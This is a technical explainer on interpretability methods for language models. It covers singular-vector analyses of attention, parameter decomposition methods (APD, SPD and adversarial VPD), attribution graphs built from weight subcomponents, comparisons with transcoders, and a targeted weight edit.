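Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the same study tested the prediction that, if singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of a score. In Pythia-160M, one to four directions typically accounted for the relative attention of heads in the indirect-object circuit. The scores became concentrated in fewer terms during training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random. The largest terms often belonged to small singular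 values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result.

This is strong evidence that singular vectors are better than arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that each one represents a single concept. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) derived directions from data instead. They multiplied queries by keys, averaged the products separately for pairs that match on some property and pairs that don't, and applied SVD to the difference between the two averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, categories such as fruits and animals each took up one direction. When the model had to recall which box held the jam, the order of the boxes took up two or three dimensions and the identity of the object nine or ten.

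ACC++ could split a property like the object's identity into ten edges, each with its own label. The method of Lee and colleagues keeps the property whole but requires knowing which property to look for. It also leaves part of the attention unexplained. Swapping the five category directions between two words moved only some of the attention from one word to the other.

### Causing attention and causing the answer

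ACC++ includes a signal in its graph because removing it, together with others, would stop a head from attending to a token. The signal may still not affect the answer, since a head can put nearly all its attention on a token and copy almost nothing from it. The clearest case is the attention sink, where heads attend to the first token when they have no useful information to move. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (Franco and Crovella) reports that ACC finds "control signals" that produce these sinks. These signals carry no information about the answer, but removing one could still disrupt the model by shifting attention to other tokens.

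The risk grows with distance from the output. The heads at the start of a trace directly affect the answer's logit, but the method selects signals further upstream only for their effect on the next head's attention. If the threshold is 0.16, a signal that lowers an attention weight from 0.17 to 0.15 can enter the graph even if that change hardly affects the head's output.

The graph can also omit things that determine the answer. If the head would attend to "Dallas" regardless, a change in what it copies from there could turn "Austin" into "Sacramento" without changing any attention weight. Neuron graphs are better suited to tracing such changes, while ACC++ explains the attention weights, which neuron graphs hold fixed. A combined graph could use signals to explain where heads attend and neurons to explain what they copy.

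## Splitting weight matrices into pieces

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix regardless of how the rest of the network uses the result. Parameter decomposition also splits weight matrices into pieces, but it learns the pieces by testing which ones the model needs on each input. Its units are parts of the weights, while neurons and SAE features are parts of the activations.

The idea is that a model doesn't use all of its weights on every input. If it has learned that Dallas is in Texas, some combination of weights must store this fact, perhaps spread over many neurons that also do other things. Removing that combination should leave the model unable to predict that Dallas is in Texas, but shouldn't change its output on a text about cooking.

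### Four demands

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four demands for the pieces:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- On that input, one can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The pieces have to add up to the original weights because they could otherwise form a different network that only imitates the model, which is a common worry about transcoders. They also have to be simple, or the whole model could count as a single piece.

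The least obvious demand is that pieces can be removed in any combination. It rules out a split in which every training text has its own made-up piece, which alone gives the model's output on that text, and one more piece makes everything sum to the original weights. The model would need only one piece per text, but the split would be a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works. It fails the demand because leaving in some of the pieces for other texts would disrupt the output. The demand also means that two pieces that cancel out, like the two heads in the earlier example, both count as needed.

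Meeting this demand would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

### An example with three neurons

Suppose three ReLU neurons read a two-dimensional input along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are the rows of the input matrix. The matrix has rank two because the input has two dimensions, but it has three natural pieces, one for each neuron. Each piece keeps one row and sets the others to zero, so it has rank one, and the three pieces add up to the matrix exactly.

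| Input | Readings of the three neurons | After the ReLU | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| (−2, 0) | −2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 |

On the input (2, 0), multiplying pieces 2 and 3 by any numbers a and b between 0 and 1 changes the readings to 2, −a and −b. The neurons still output 2, 0 and 0, so removing either piece or both, wholly or partly, doesn't change their outputs on this input.

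Singular value decomposition gives only two pieces. One reads along (1, 0) and writes (1, −0.5, −0.5) to the neurons, and the other reads along (0, 1) and writes (0, 0.87, −0.87). Removing either piece changes the output on the input (−1, 1.73). Neuron 2 outputs 1.5 instead of 2 without the first piece, and neurons 2 and 3 both output 0.5 without the second. The two singular values are equal, so this pair of pieces isn't unique.

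This example depends on the ReLUs. Without them, removing piece 2 would change the output on (2, 0) from (2, −1, −1) to (2, 0, −1). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested a similar contrast in a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and recovers them with ReLUs. Their method could use up to 20 pieces per matrix, but it split the compressing matrix into five, one for each feature. When they inserted a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle of the network, the method split that matrix into only two pieces, although all five features pass through it.

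The identity matrix can't be split into one piece per feature. With three features 120 degrees apart, each piece would have to output two thirds of the input's component along its feature for the pieces to sum to the identity. Removing two of the pieces would then shrink an input along the remaining feature's direction to two thirds of its length. A transcoder has no such constraint, so it could keep finding narrower features in a layer like this as its dictionary grows.

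Trained language models may not divide this neatly. In the example, each neuron belongs to one piece, but a neuron in a language model usually takes part in several mechanisms. If two pieces feed the same neuron on the same input, removing one changes how the neuron responds to the other. It is unclear how often a model's mechanisms can be separated in its weights.

### Attribution-based decomposition

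Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors of the same length. Each of these components can therefore span several layers. Training involves three losses:

- The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
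- The difference between the network's output and the output with only the k most important components. APD estimates their importance from gradients.
- A penalty on the singular values of the components in use, which encourages them to have low rank.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error, but it has serious drawbacks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. Researchers have to choose k in advance, and APD works only in a narrow range of settings. Gradients can also poorly predict the effect of removing a component. APD always removes all the unselected components together, so it never tests other combinations.

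### Stochastic decomposition

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, fixes most of these problems. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A subcomponent is the product of a vector v that reads and a vector u that writes:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, subcomponent c contributes (v_c · x) u_c to the output. A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix requires 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as in the three-neuron example.

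SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove any share of the subcomponent without changing the output, while a subcomponent with a g of 1 has to stay. A very small network for each subcomponent predicts g from the subcomponent's own reading, v · x.

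To train these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6, and with g = 1 it is 1 for any r. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The only way to satisfy both is to give a high g to the subcomponents the network needs on that input.

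SPD recovered the directions in the five-feature network almost exactly, with lengths within 1% of the true ones, while APD had shrunk them by about 10%. In a network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, APD had split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, apparently by mistake. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network needs together, so they form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a bad choice of k.

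SPD split this matrix into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance was too high. The researchers later traced this to a bug that allowed slightly negative masks, according to their post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### An induction model and two facts in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. They put a small attention layer in front of the networks that predict subcomponents' importance, because a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on other tokens. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a network that sees only one word at a time would have to treat both instances of "bank" alike, although the later one probably matters more for what follows "manager".

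They first trained a toy model with two one-head attention layers on a copying task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The model finds this token in the same two steps that previous token heads and induction heads use in GPT-2 small, then copies it. SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix, each used almost only at the expected positions. It found eleven in the second value matrix, and the model used about five of them at a time, presumably because this matrix has to pass on which of 128 tokens to copy.

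The decomposition closely matched the original model's output, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably (a KL divergence of 0.385).

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two of these, in the first MLP layer, were specific to "obe" and "Bryant", and one was specific to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original weights made the right sport much less likely in that athlete's sentence and had little effect on the other sentence. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit worked only from athlete to sport.

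Two sentences, however, leave most of the decomposition undetermined, because they involve only a small part of the space of possible activations. A subcomponent can have any effect on inputs outside that part. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) tested this kind of decomposition on two short pieces of code. Together, the subcomponents reconstructed the target outputs correctly, but removing any one of them had heavy side effects on other text.

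### Adversarial decomposition

The current method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere. It keeps SPD's subcomponents and masks, and also searches for the masks that most damage the model's output.

Suppose 100 of a model's subcomponents are labeled unnecessary on some input. Half of them add 0.1 to a logit and half subtract 0.1. Random masks remove about as much from one half as from the other, so they typically change the logit by only about 0.3. Removing all 50 that add to the logit and keeping the rest lowers it by 5, but random masks will almost never produce this combination. When the VPD team trained a decomposition without the adversarial search, they found masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

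VPD also makes sure that the pieces add up to the original weights. For each matrix W, it defines a remainder

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide complicated computations. VPD therefore fixes its causal importance at zero, which means that the model has to work whatever share of the remainder one removes. The matrix that the masked model uses at a given token is

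W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

A single large transformer predicts all the causal importances, rather than a separate small network for each subcomponent. It receives the activations that enter every weight matrix in the model, at every position in the text, and can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It can therefore use information that the model itself doesn't have at a given position. The masks limit this advantage, because the transformer's predictions determine only which subcomponents have to stay, not what happens to the rest.

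For the same reason, the VPD team don't train the model to work with the importances themselves as masks. They say this would give almost perfect reconstruction without capturing more of the original computation.

### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together by minimising

L = 0.5 L_adv + 0.5 L_rand + 0.0002 L_imp + 0.0001 L_freq + 10⁷ L_Δ

These are the weights for the language model described below. With D for the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and the masked model, the terms are:

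| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | D, with every r chosen to make D as large as possible | Withstand the worst removals |
| L_rand | D, with every r random | Withstand typical removals |
| L_imp | average over tokens of Σ_c g_cᵖ | Need few subcomponents per token |
| L_freq | average over tokens of Σ_c g_cᵖ · log₂(1 + n_c) | Keep each subcomponent simple |
| L_Δ | average squared entry of Δ | Keep the remainder small |

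Here n_c is the sum of g_cᵖ over all tokens in the batch, roughly the number of times the model needs subcomponent c. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A larger exponent makes optimisation easier, while a smaller one comes closer to counting the subcomponents. For example, an importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to n_c when p is 2, but 0.16 when p is 0.4.

The frequency term is there because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated mechanisms. The VPD team saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when its reading was strongly positive and another when strongly negative. Suppose a subcomponent serves two such mechanisms, and the model needs each on 100 tokens in a batch, never both at once. Splitting the subcomponent in two doesn't reduce L_imp, because the model needs one subcomponent on each of the 200 tokens either way. But it reduces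 the total frequency penalty from 200 × log₂(201) ≈ 1,530 to 2 × 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 1,332.

### The size of the decomposition

The VPD team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. About 28 million of these are in the 24 attention and MLP matrices, and the team left out the embedding and output matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents in total. Only 9,972 had a mean causal importance above one in a million at the end of training, and the model needed 205 of them on an average token:

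| Layer | Subcomponents allowed | In use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The method can split a matrix into more subcomponents than its rank, but here the total number in use is smaller than the matrices' maximum total rank. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, so singular value decomposition could produce up to 18,432 pieces. Unless the matrices' actual ranks are much lower, a good part of the weights must lie in subcomponents that the model almost never needs, or in the remainder.

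The decomposition also took a lot of compute for such a small model. Based on its listed dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to split. The team trained the decomposition on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as it had used to train the model itself.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied parameter decomposition only to models at least ten times smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public sparse autoencoders.

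Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs. On those inputs, the subcomponents must account for all of the model's computation, even when an adversary removes any share of the remaining weights. On ordinary text, the remaining weights stay in place and do the computation that the subcomponents don't. They applied this method to the same four-layer model, using code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, as the chosen input. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents.

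They also decomposed a 12-layer model, with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, on the phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". When they swapped the writing vectors of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training doesn't optimise for such swaps, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents store these associations. It is an easy case, though, because each association is a short memorised sequence.

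### How strict the adversary should be

The four-layer decomposition only partly meets the demand that any combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents be removable. The VPD team tested this by searching for the most damaging masks on 128 new texts. The masked model's predictions had a KL divergence from the original's of 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations therefore completely changes the output.

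It isn't clear how much this matters, because a perfect score would also be a bad sign. A model that stores many mechanisms in superposition gets a little interference from all the ones it isn't using. This interference normally averages out, like the 100 small contributions in the earlier example, but an adversary that knows the input can remove all the contributions of one sign, so the rest no longer cancel out. Preventing this would require counting every mechanism that interferes slightly as "needed", even though the model isn't using it.

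VPD therefore makes it harder for the adversary to adapt to a single text. In the evaluation, the adversary has to use the same r for a subcomponent on all 128 texts. During training, it keeps one set of values from batch to batch and gets only a few steps to improve them on each batch. This adversary should mostly find flaws that affect many inputs.

This still doesn't determine how many steps the decomposition should withstand. The team suggest a practical standard: it should survive the removals a researcher would realistically make when studying or editing the model. They think a better decomposition could be much more robust than theirs.

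### Simplicity and clustering

There is no general measure of how simple a piece of a computation is, so VPD uses rank and frequency as substitutes. The team chose the logarithm in L_freq mostly by trial and error, but they also argue that a subcomponent the model needs more often has to be specified more precisely to keep the total error low, so it takes more bits to describe. However, a short description of the weights in use isn't necessarily a short description of the computation, which also depends on how the pieces interact in the nonlinearities.

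Subcomponents are also not yet complete mechanisms, since each belongs to one matrix. The rank-50 component in the toy network and any mechanism that spans several layers only appear after grouping. The VPD team propose merging groups so as to minimise

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which the model needs group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the cost of naming a group, and the other part is the cost of describing its contents. Two equally common subcomponents should merge if α is less than

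(q / (1 − q)) · (log₂ k / 2)

where q is the probability that the model needs one, given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups, this limit is 6.6 if q is 0.5 and 26.6 if q is 0.8. The choice of α therefore largely determines which subcomponents count as one mechanism, and the team didn't tune it carefully. The method also looks only at subcomponents that the model needs on the same token. It would miss the connection between a query subcomponent at one word and the key subcomponent it matches at an earlier word.

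The team rarely used these groups because they found most subcomponents understandable individually. Grouping subcomponents only after training also makes the training stricter than it needs to be, because the adversary can remove two subcomponents separately even if they belong to the same mechanism.

### Other runs and larger models

Like SAEs, VPD can give different results from different random starting values. The VPD team matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing vectors and 0.52 for the reading vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, but only 0.44 when trained like VPD, to reproduce the model's final predictions. The training objective may therefore explain much of the gap between VPD and ordinary transcoders.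 The team suspect that a model has many equally good decompositions.

Results so far on larger models are discouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. A language model then saw five excerpts, four on which the same subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing. With the paper's own method, it succeeded 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

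Their method trains an SAE alongside the subcomponents and uses its features to decide which subcomponents are active. It also learns from the matrix's output, while VPD learns from the model's final predictions, many layers later. Deleting selected subcomponents from the weights changed the intended features 2.7 to 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random ones. For VPD, the ratio was 0.5 to 0.9.

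Others may get better results with VPD, because it needs careful tuning for each new model and Cao and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method. Their method drops two of the four demands: its subcomponents don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't train against removing the inactive ones in different combinations. The pieces it finds are easier to understand, but there is less reason to believe they are the ones the model uses.

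## Graphs built from pieces of weights

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so listing the subcomponents a model needs for a prediction doesn't explain the prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* joins them into attribution graphs for the same four-layer model. These graphs can show why the model attends to a token, which neuron graphs and most transcoder graphs leave out. They also led the VPD team to doubt many of the small circuits that other researchers have found.

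### Attention shared between heads

VPD splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer, so one subcomponent can write to all six heads at once. If a query subcomponent reads along v_q and a key subcomponent reads along v_k, the pair adds

(xᵢ · v_q) × (u_q · u_k) × (xⱼ · v_k)

to a head's score for attending from position i to position j. Here u_q and u_k are the parts of the two writing vectors that go to that head. The same pair can therefore add a lot to the score in one head and little in another. The model rotates queries and keys by position, so u_q · u_k also depends on the distance between the tokens.

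One head in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together seem to cause this in all of them. The model needs the query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and they interact most strongly at short distances. When the VPD team ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

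The heads don't seem to be copies of each other, though. The parts of the residual stream they read from overlap about as much as they would for random matrices, which weakly suggests that each head carries different information forward.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes most heads attend to the most recent of these boundaries, at distances that vary by head. Other pairs are more selective. The query subcomponent for forms of "be", mentioned earlier, pairs with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds to "there", "here" and "it". Both pairs work mainly in one head. The first pair often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

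All these examples come from layer 1, where VPD uses the fewest subcomponents. The team suspect their decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". The ablation is still good evidence for the previous-token pair, because it changed the original model's attention.

### Edges between subcomponents

A subcomponent's activation in these graphs is its reading, v · x. The weight of an edge is

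source's activation × source's causal importance × ∂(target's activation) / ∂(source's activation)

The gradient stops at all other subcomponents, as in the neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues, so an edge measures only direct influence. Unlike in those graphs, the gradient can pass through the softmax that sets the attention weights, so query and key subcomponents can be nodes, with edges to the subcomponents that write the attention layer's output.

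The drawback is that effects estimated from gradients through a softmax can be badly wrong. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.99, and a source contributes 6 to that token's score. Removing the source would lower the weight to about 0.20, a drop of 0.79. But the gradient at 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.01, and multiplying it by 6 gives an estimated drop of about 0.06. ACC++ reduces this problem by averaging gradients, but the VPD graphs use a single gradient.

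### Pruning for one prediction

Most prompts activate hundreds of subcomponents, because the model predicts a next token at every position and the decomposition has to reproduce all these predictions in full. To explain one of them, the VPD team keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importances g for a single prompt, by minimising

−log(probability of the chosen token with masked weights) + λ × (sum of gᵖ), with p = 0.3

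The masks are random or adversarial, as in the original training. With only one prompt, the adversary could easily exploit noise from mechanisms the model isn't using. It therefore chooses masks only for the subcomponents that the model originally needed on this prompt, and the rest get random masks.

For comparison, the team also pruned graphs without random or adversarial masks. It used the importances as the masks, so a subcomponent with an importance of zero was always completely absent. This resembles the mask-learning methods other researchers use to find circuits.

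### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. After "The prince lost", it gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The pruned graphs assign these probabilities to the same words:

| Graph | Subcomponents | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", pruned with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
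| "her", pruned without one | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", pruned with an adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

In the 150-node graph, the two largest contributions to "her" come from separate pathways. One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP layer detect that the word is female. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". The query and key involved are active almost everywhere, so the information seems to be carried by a routine tendency to attend to the previous token. The other pathway starts at "lost", where it detects a verb and raises the probability of a pronoun.

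The six nodes of the small graph correspond almost exactly to the strongest nodes in these two pathways. They also work on "The lady lost", at the same token positions. However, they are not the whole mechanism, because an adversary that controls the supposedly unneeded subcomponents can eliminate the prediction. The VPD team think the six nodes are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the mechanisms that would predict something else.

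An experiment on the original model supports the first pathway. When the team removed the subcomponent that writes the information about "princess" at the end of the pathway, the top prediction changed to "his". This suggests that "his" is the model's default, which "princess" overrides. A six-node graph for the prince prompt also predicts "his" when it runs on the princess prompt. One subcomponent in the pathway has a less clear role, because it responds to some scientific text as well as to female names and text about women.

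The adversarially pruned graphs for the two prompts share 95 nodes at the same positions, including the pathway from "lost". The team leave most of the princess graph's 150 nodes uninterpreted.

### Closing a bracket

In the other main example, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after the prompt "< u , v". The adversarially pruned graph has 158 nodes, most of which seem to deal with brackets and other delimiters.

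Attention carries information about the opening bracket to "v" in more than one step. In layer 1, the model attends back to the bracket partly by default and partly because the bracket is a formatting boundary. The information retrieved there helps produce a more specific query in layer 2, which matches an opening delimiter. A graph with frozen attention weights would show the information arriving at "v", but not that one attention step helped cause the next.

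The team tested these steps by removing the relevant attention-output subcomponents from the original model at "v":

- Without those in layer 1, the probability of the right bracket fell to 0.015.
- Without those in layer 2, it fell to 0.02, while the probability of a round closing bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279.
- Without those in layer 3, it fell only to 0.498. This test left one nearly always active subcomponent in place, because removing it destroys the prediction altogether.

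The layer 2 result suggests that the model still represented that a bracket was open, but not which kind. Removing two subcomponents from the later MLP layers had a similar effect. The probability fell to 0.158 without one, to 0.243 without the other and to 0.046 without both, and other delimiters became more likely.

The interpretation also explains a prediction the team hadn't set out to study. None of the attention steps depends on the comma, so the model might predict a closing bracket right after "u", and it does, but with a probability of only 0.119.

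### Doubts about small circuits

The bracket example also shows that a common kind of test, which completely removes everything outside a graph, can make a necessary part look unnecessary. The layer 1 attention subcomponents are necessary in the original model. But removing them from the 158-node graph left the probability of the right bracket at about 1 when the importances were used as masks. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model. The difference is presumably because complete removal also eliminates the competing predictions.

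The VPD team think this problem affects a large share of the circuits found by masking without an adversary. Random masks don't seem to solve it. When the team used random masks to prune a graph for the princess prompt, the resulting graph had 14 nodes and failed against the adversary as badly as the six-node graph did.

They are probably right that small circuits often omit much of the computation. GPT-2's redundant and opposing heads led to similar problems. However, part of the effect here could come from their loss, which rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one close to the model's own 0.586. Deleting mechanisms that favour other words therefore improved the loss. A loss based on matching the model's full distribution at that position would have penalised these deletions. The paper describes such a version, but the case studies don't use it.

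The adversarial test is also stricter than what most circuit research claims to show. A circuit can produce a behaviour on its own even if some unusual combination of the model's other parts would disrupt it. The six-node graph passes this weaker test but fails as a complete account of the prediction. The 150-node graph also fails, to a lesser extent, because its probability for "her" falls below the model's after only four adversarial steps. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model and uses learned masks, so it doesn't directly test circuits that researchers choose by attribution scores, such as the neuron graphs.

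### What an attribution graph leaves out

Even a graph with all the right nodes and edges wouldn't fully explain the model's computation. The VPD team point out that one can't compute the model's output from an attribution graph alone. The graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, but not what function connects them.

For example, suppose two sources, a and b, both have an activation of 2. One target computes a + b and gets 4. Another computes ReLU(a + b − 3) and gets 1. The gradients are 1 in both cases, so every edge has a weight of 2 × 1 = 2. If one source is removed, the first target falls to 2 and the second falls to 0. The edge weights don't show that the second target needs both sources to be active.

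A complete explanation would be a computational graph that shows how each value follows from earlier ones. This should be fairly easy to work out for subcomponents that read directly from the residual stream, because the steps before them are nearly linear. It is much harder for those that read the output of MLP neurons or attention heads.

The team made a rough measurement of how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons on the same token. Most pairs in the first MLP layer interact little. Many of the exceptions are pairs of closely related subcomponents, or include one of the few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. This is encouraging, but the second MLP layer (layer 1) has many more interactions, and the measure doesn't show how much any interaction affects the output.

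The objection also applies, to different degrees, to the other attribution graphs. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input, which then passes through a known nonlinearity, so one can recompute the feature's activation. But this explains only the replacement model on one prompt, with the attention weights taken as given. VPD works with the original weights and nonlinearities, but doesn't yet explain what the nonlinearities do.

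### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

A graph also can't be more faithful than the subcomponents it uses. The VPD team measured how well the model predicts new text when they keep different parts of the decomposition. The loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct next token), so lower is better. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

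| What remains | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

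The small subset of weight pieces that the model supposedly needs at each token therefore predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. Because loss falls slowly late in training, the gap in loss is smaller than that figure suggests. An earlier study replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, and the corresponding figure was 10%. VPD replaces all the attention and MLP matrices at once, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is only rough.

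The table also shows that the "unneeded" subcomponents still have an effect, since the loss is lower when random masks leave some of them in than when they are removed completely.

Adversarial masks do far more damage. The divergence from the original predictions rises from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is confidently wrong. A decomposition may not need to withstand every adversary, but this result makes it less certain that researchers could safely combine the explanations of many prompts.

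### Comparison with transcoders

The VPD team trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. When the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to reproduce the MLP outputs, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held whether the team counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or active parameters.

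But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which gives it an advantage in a test of those predictions. When the transcoders trained on the final predictions too, VPD's clear lead disappeared. The results then depended on what the transcoders received as input. With clean inputs, each one sees the original residual stream. With passed-on errors, it sees a stream that already contains the mistakes of earlier replacements. The increases in loss were:

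| Units | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with passed-on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with passed-on errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did as well as VPD or better under the conditions they had trained for, but much worse when the conditions changed. This suggests that they had partly learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating each MLP layer. VPD's stability is an advantage, but the corrected replacement models behind the best-known attribution graphs avoid the mismatch by giving every transcoder clean inputs. The transcoders also trained on only 500 million tokens, compared with VPD's 13 billion.

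VPD seems to have a clearer advantage on feature splitting. The team trained decompositions with half to four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This fits the earlier argument that VPD's requirements rule out pieces made for a single text.

A second comparison counted units with several close matches in a larger version of the same decomposition, which would suggest splitting. Such units made up 57% of per-layer transcoder features but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. This comparison is less convincing because VPD subcomponents from different runs often don't match closely.

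The team also compared interpretability, using an odd-one-out test like the one described earlier. VPD subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, and better than features from transcoders trained on the final predictions. But VPD's scores were much lower before the team excluded importances below 0.1. They argue the cutoff is reasonable because subcomponents with such small importances hardly improve the loss.

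It's uncertain whether this would hold in larger models. Cao and colleagues got near-chance scores on Gemma and Qwen, which suggests it might not, but they trained on only 2 billion tokens and used an importance network half as wide. The VPD team's own graphs were also cleaner for a two-layer model that had learned only simple stories. None of these tests compares a VPD graph with a transcoder graph of the same prompt, so there is no direct evidence about which explains a prediction better.

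### Editing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model's computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. The VPD team found six subcomponents in an MLP output matrix that respond to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed what one of them writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

With u and v for the writing and reading vectors and d for the direction that raises the logit of "o", scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

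W′ = W − (u + αd)vᵀ

This replaces the old subcomponent with one that writes −αd, where α sets the strength of the edit. The subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes the product raise the logit of "o".

The edit worked, but it slightly changed predictions elsewhere. The team compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. A LoRA trained on only ten examples had a better trade-off between producing "o" and preserving the 20 tokens on either side, but a worse one across the whole dataset. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had the better trade-off in both comparisons. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real computational machinery. That seems fair, although the team picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to be only about emoticons.

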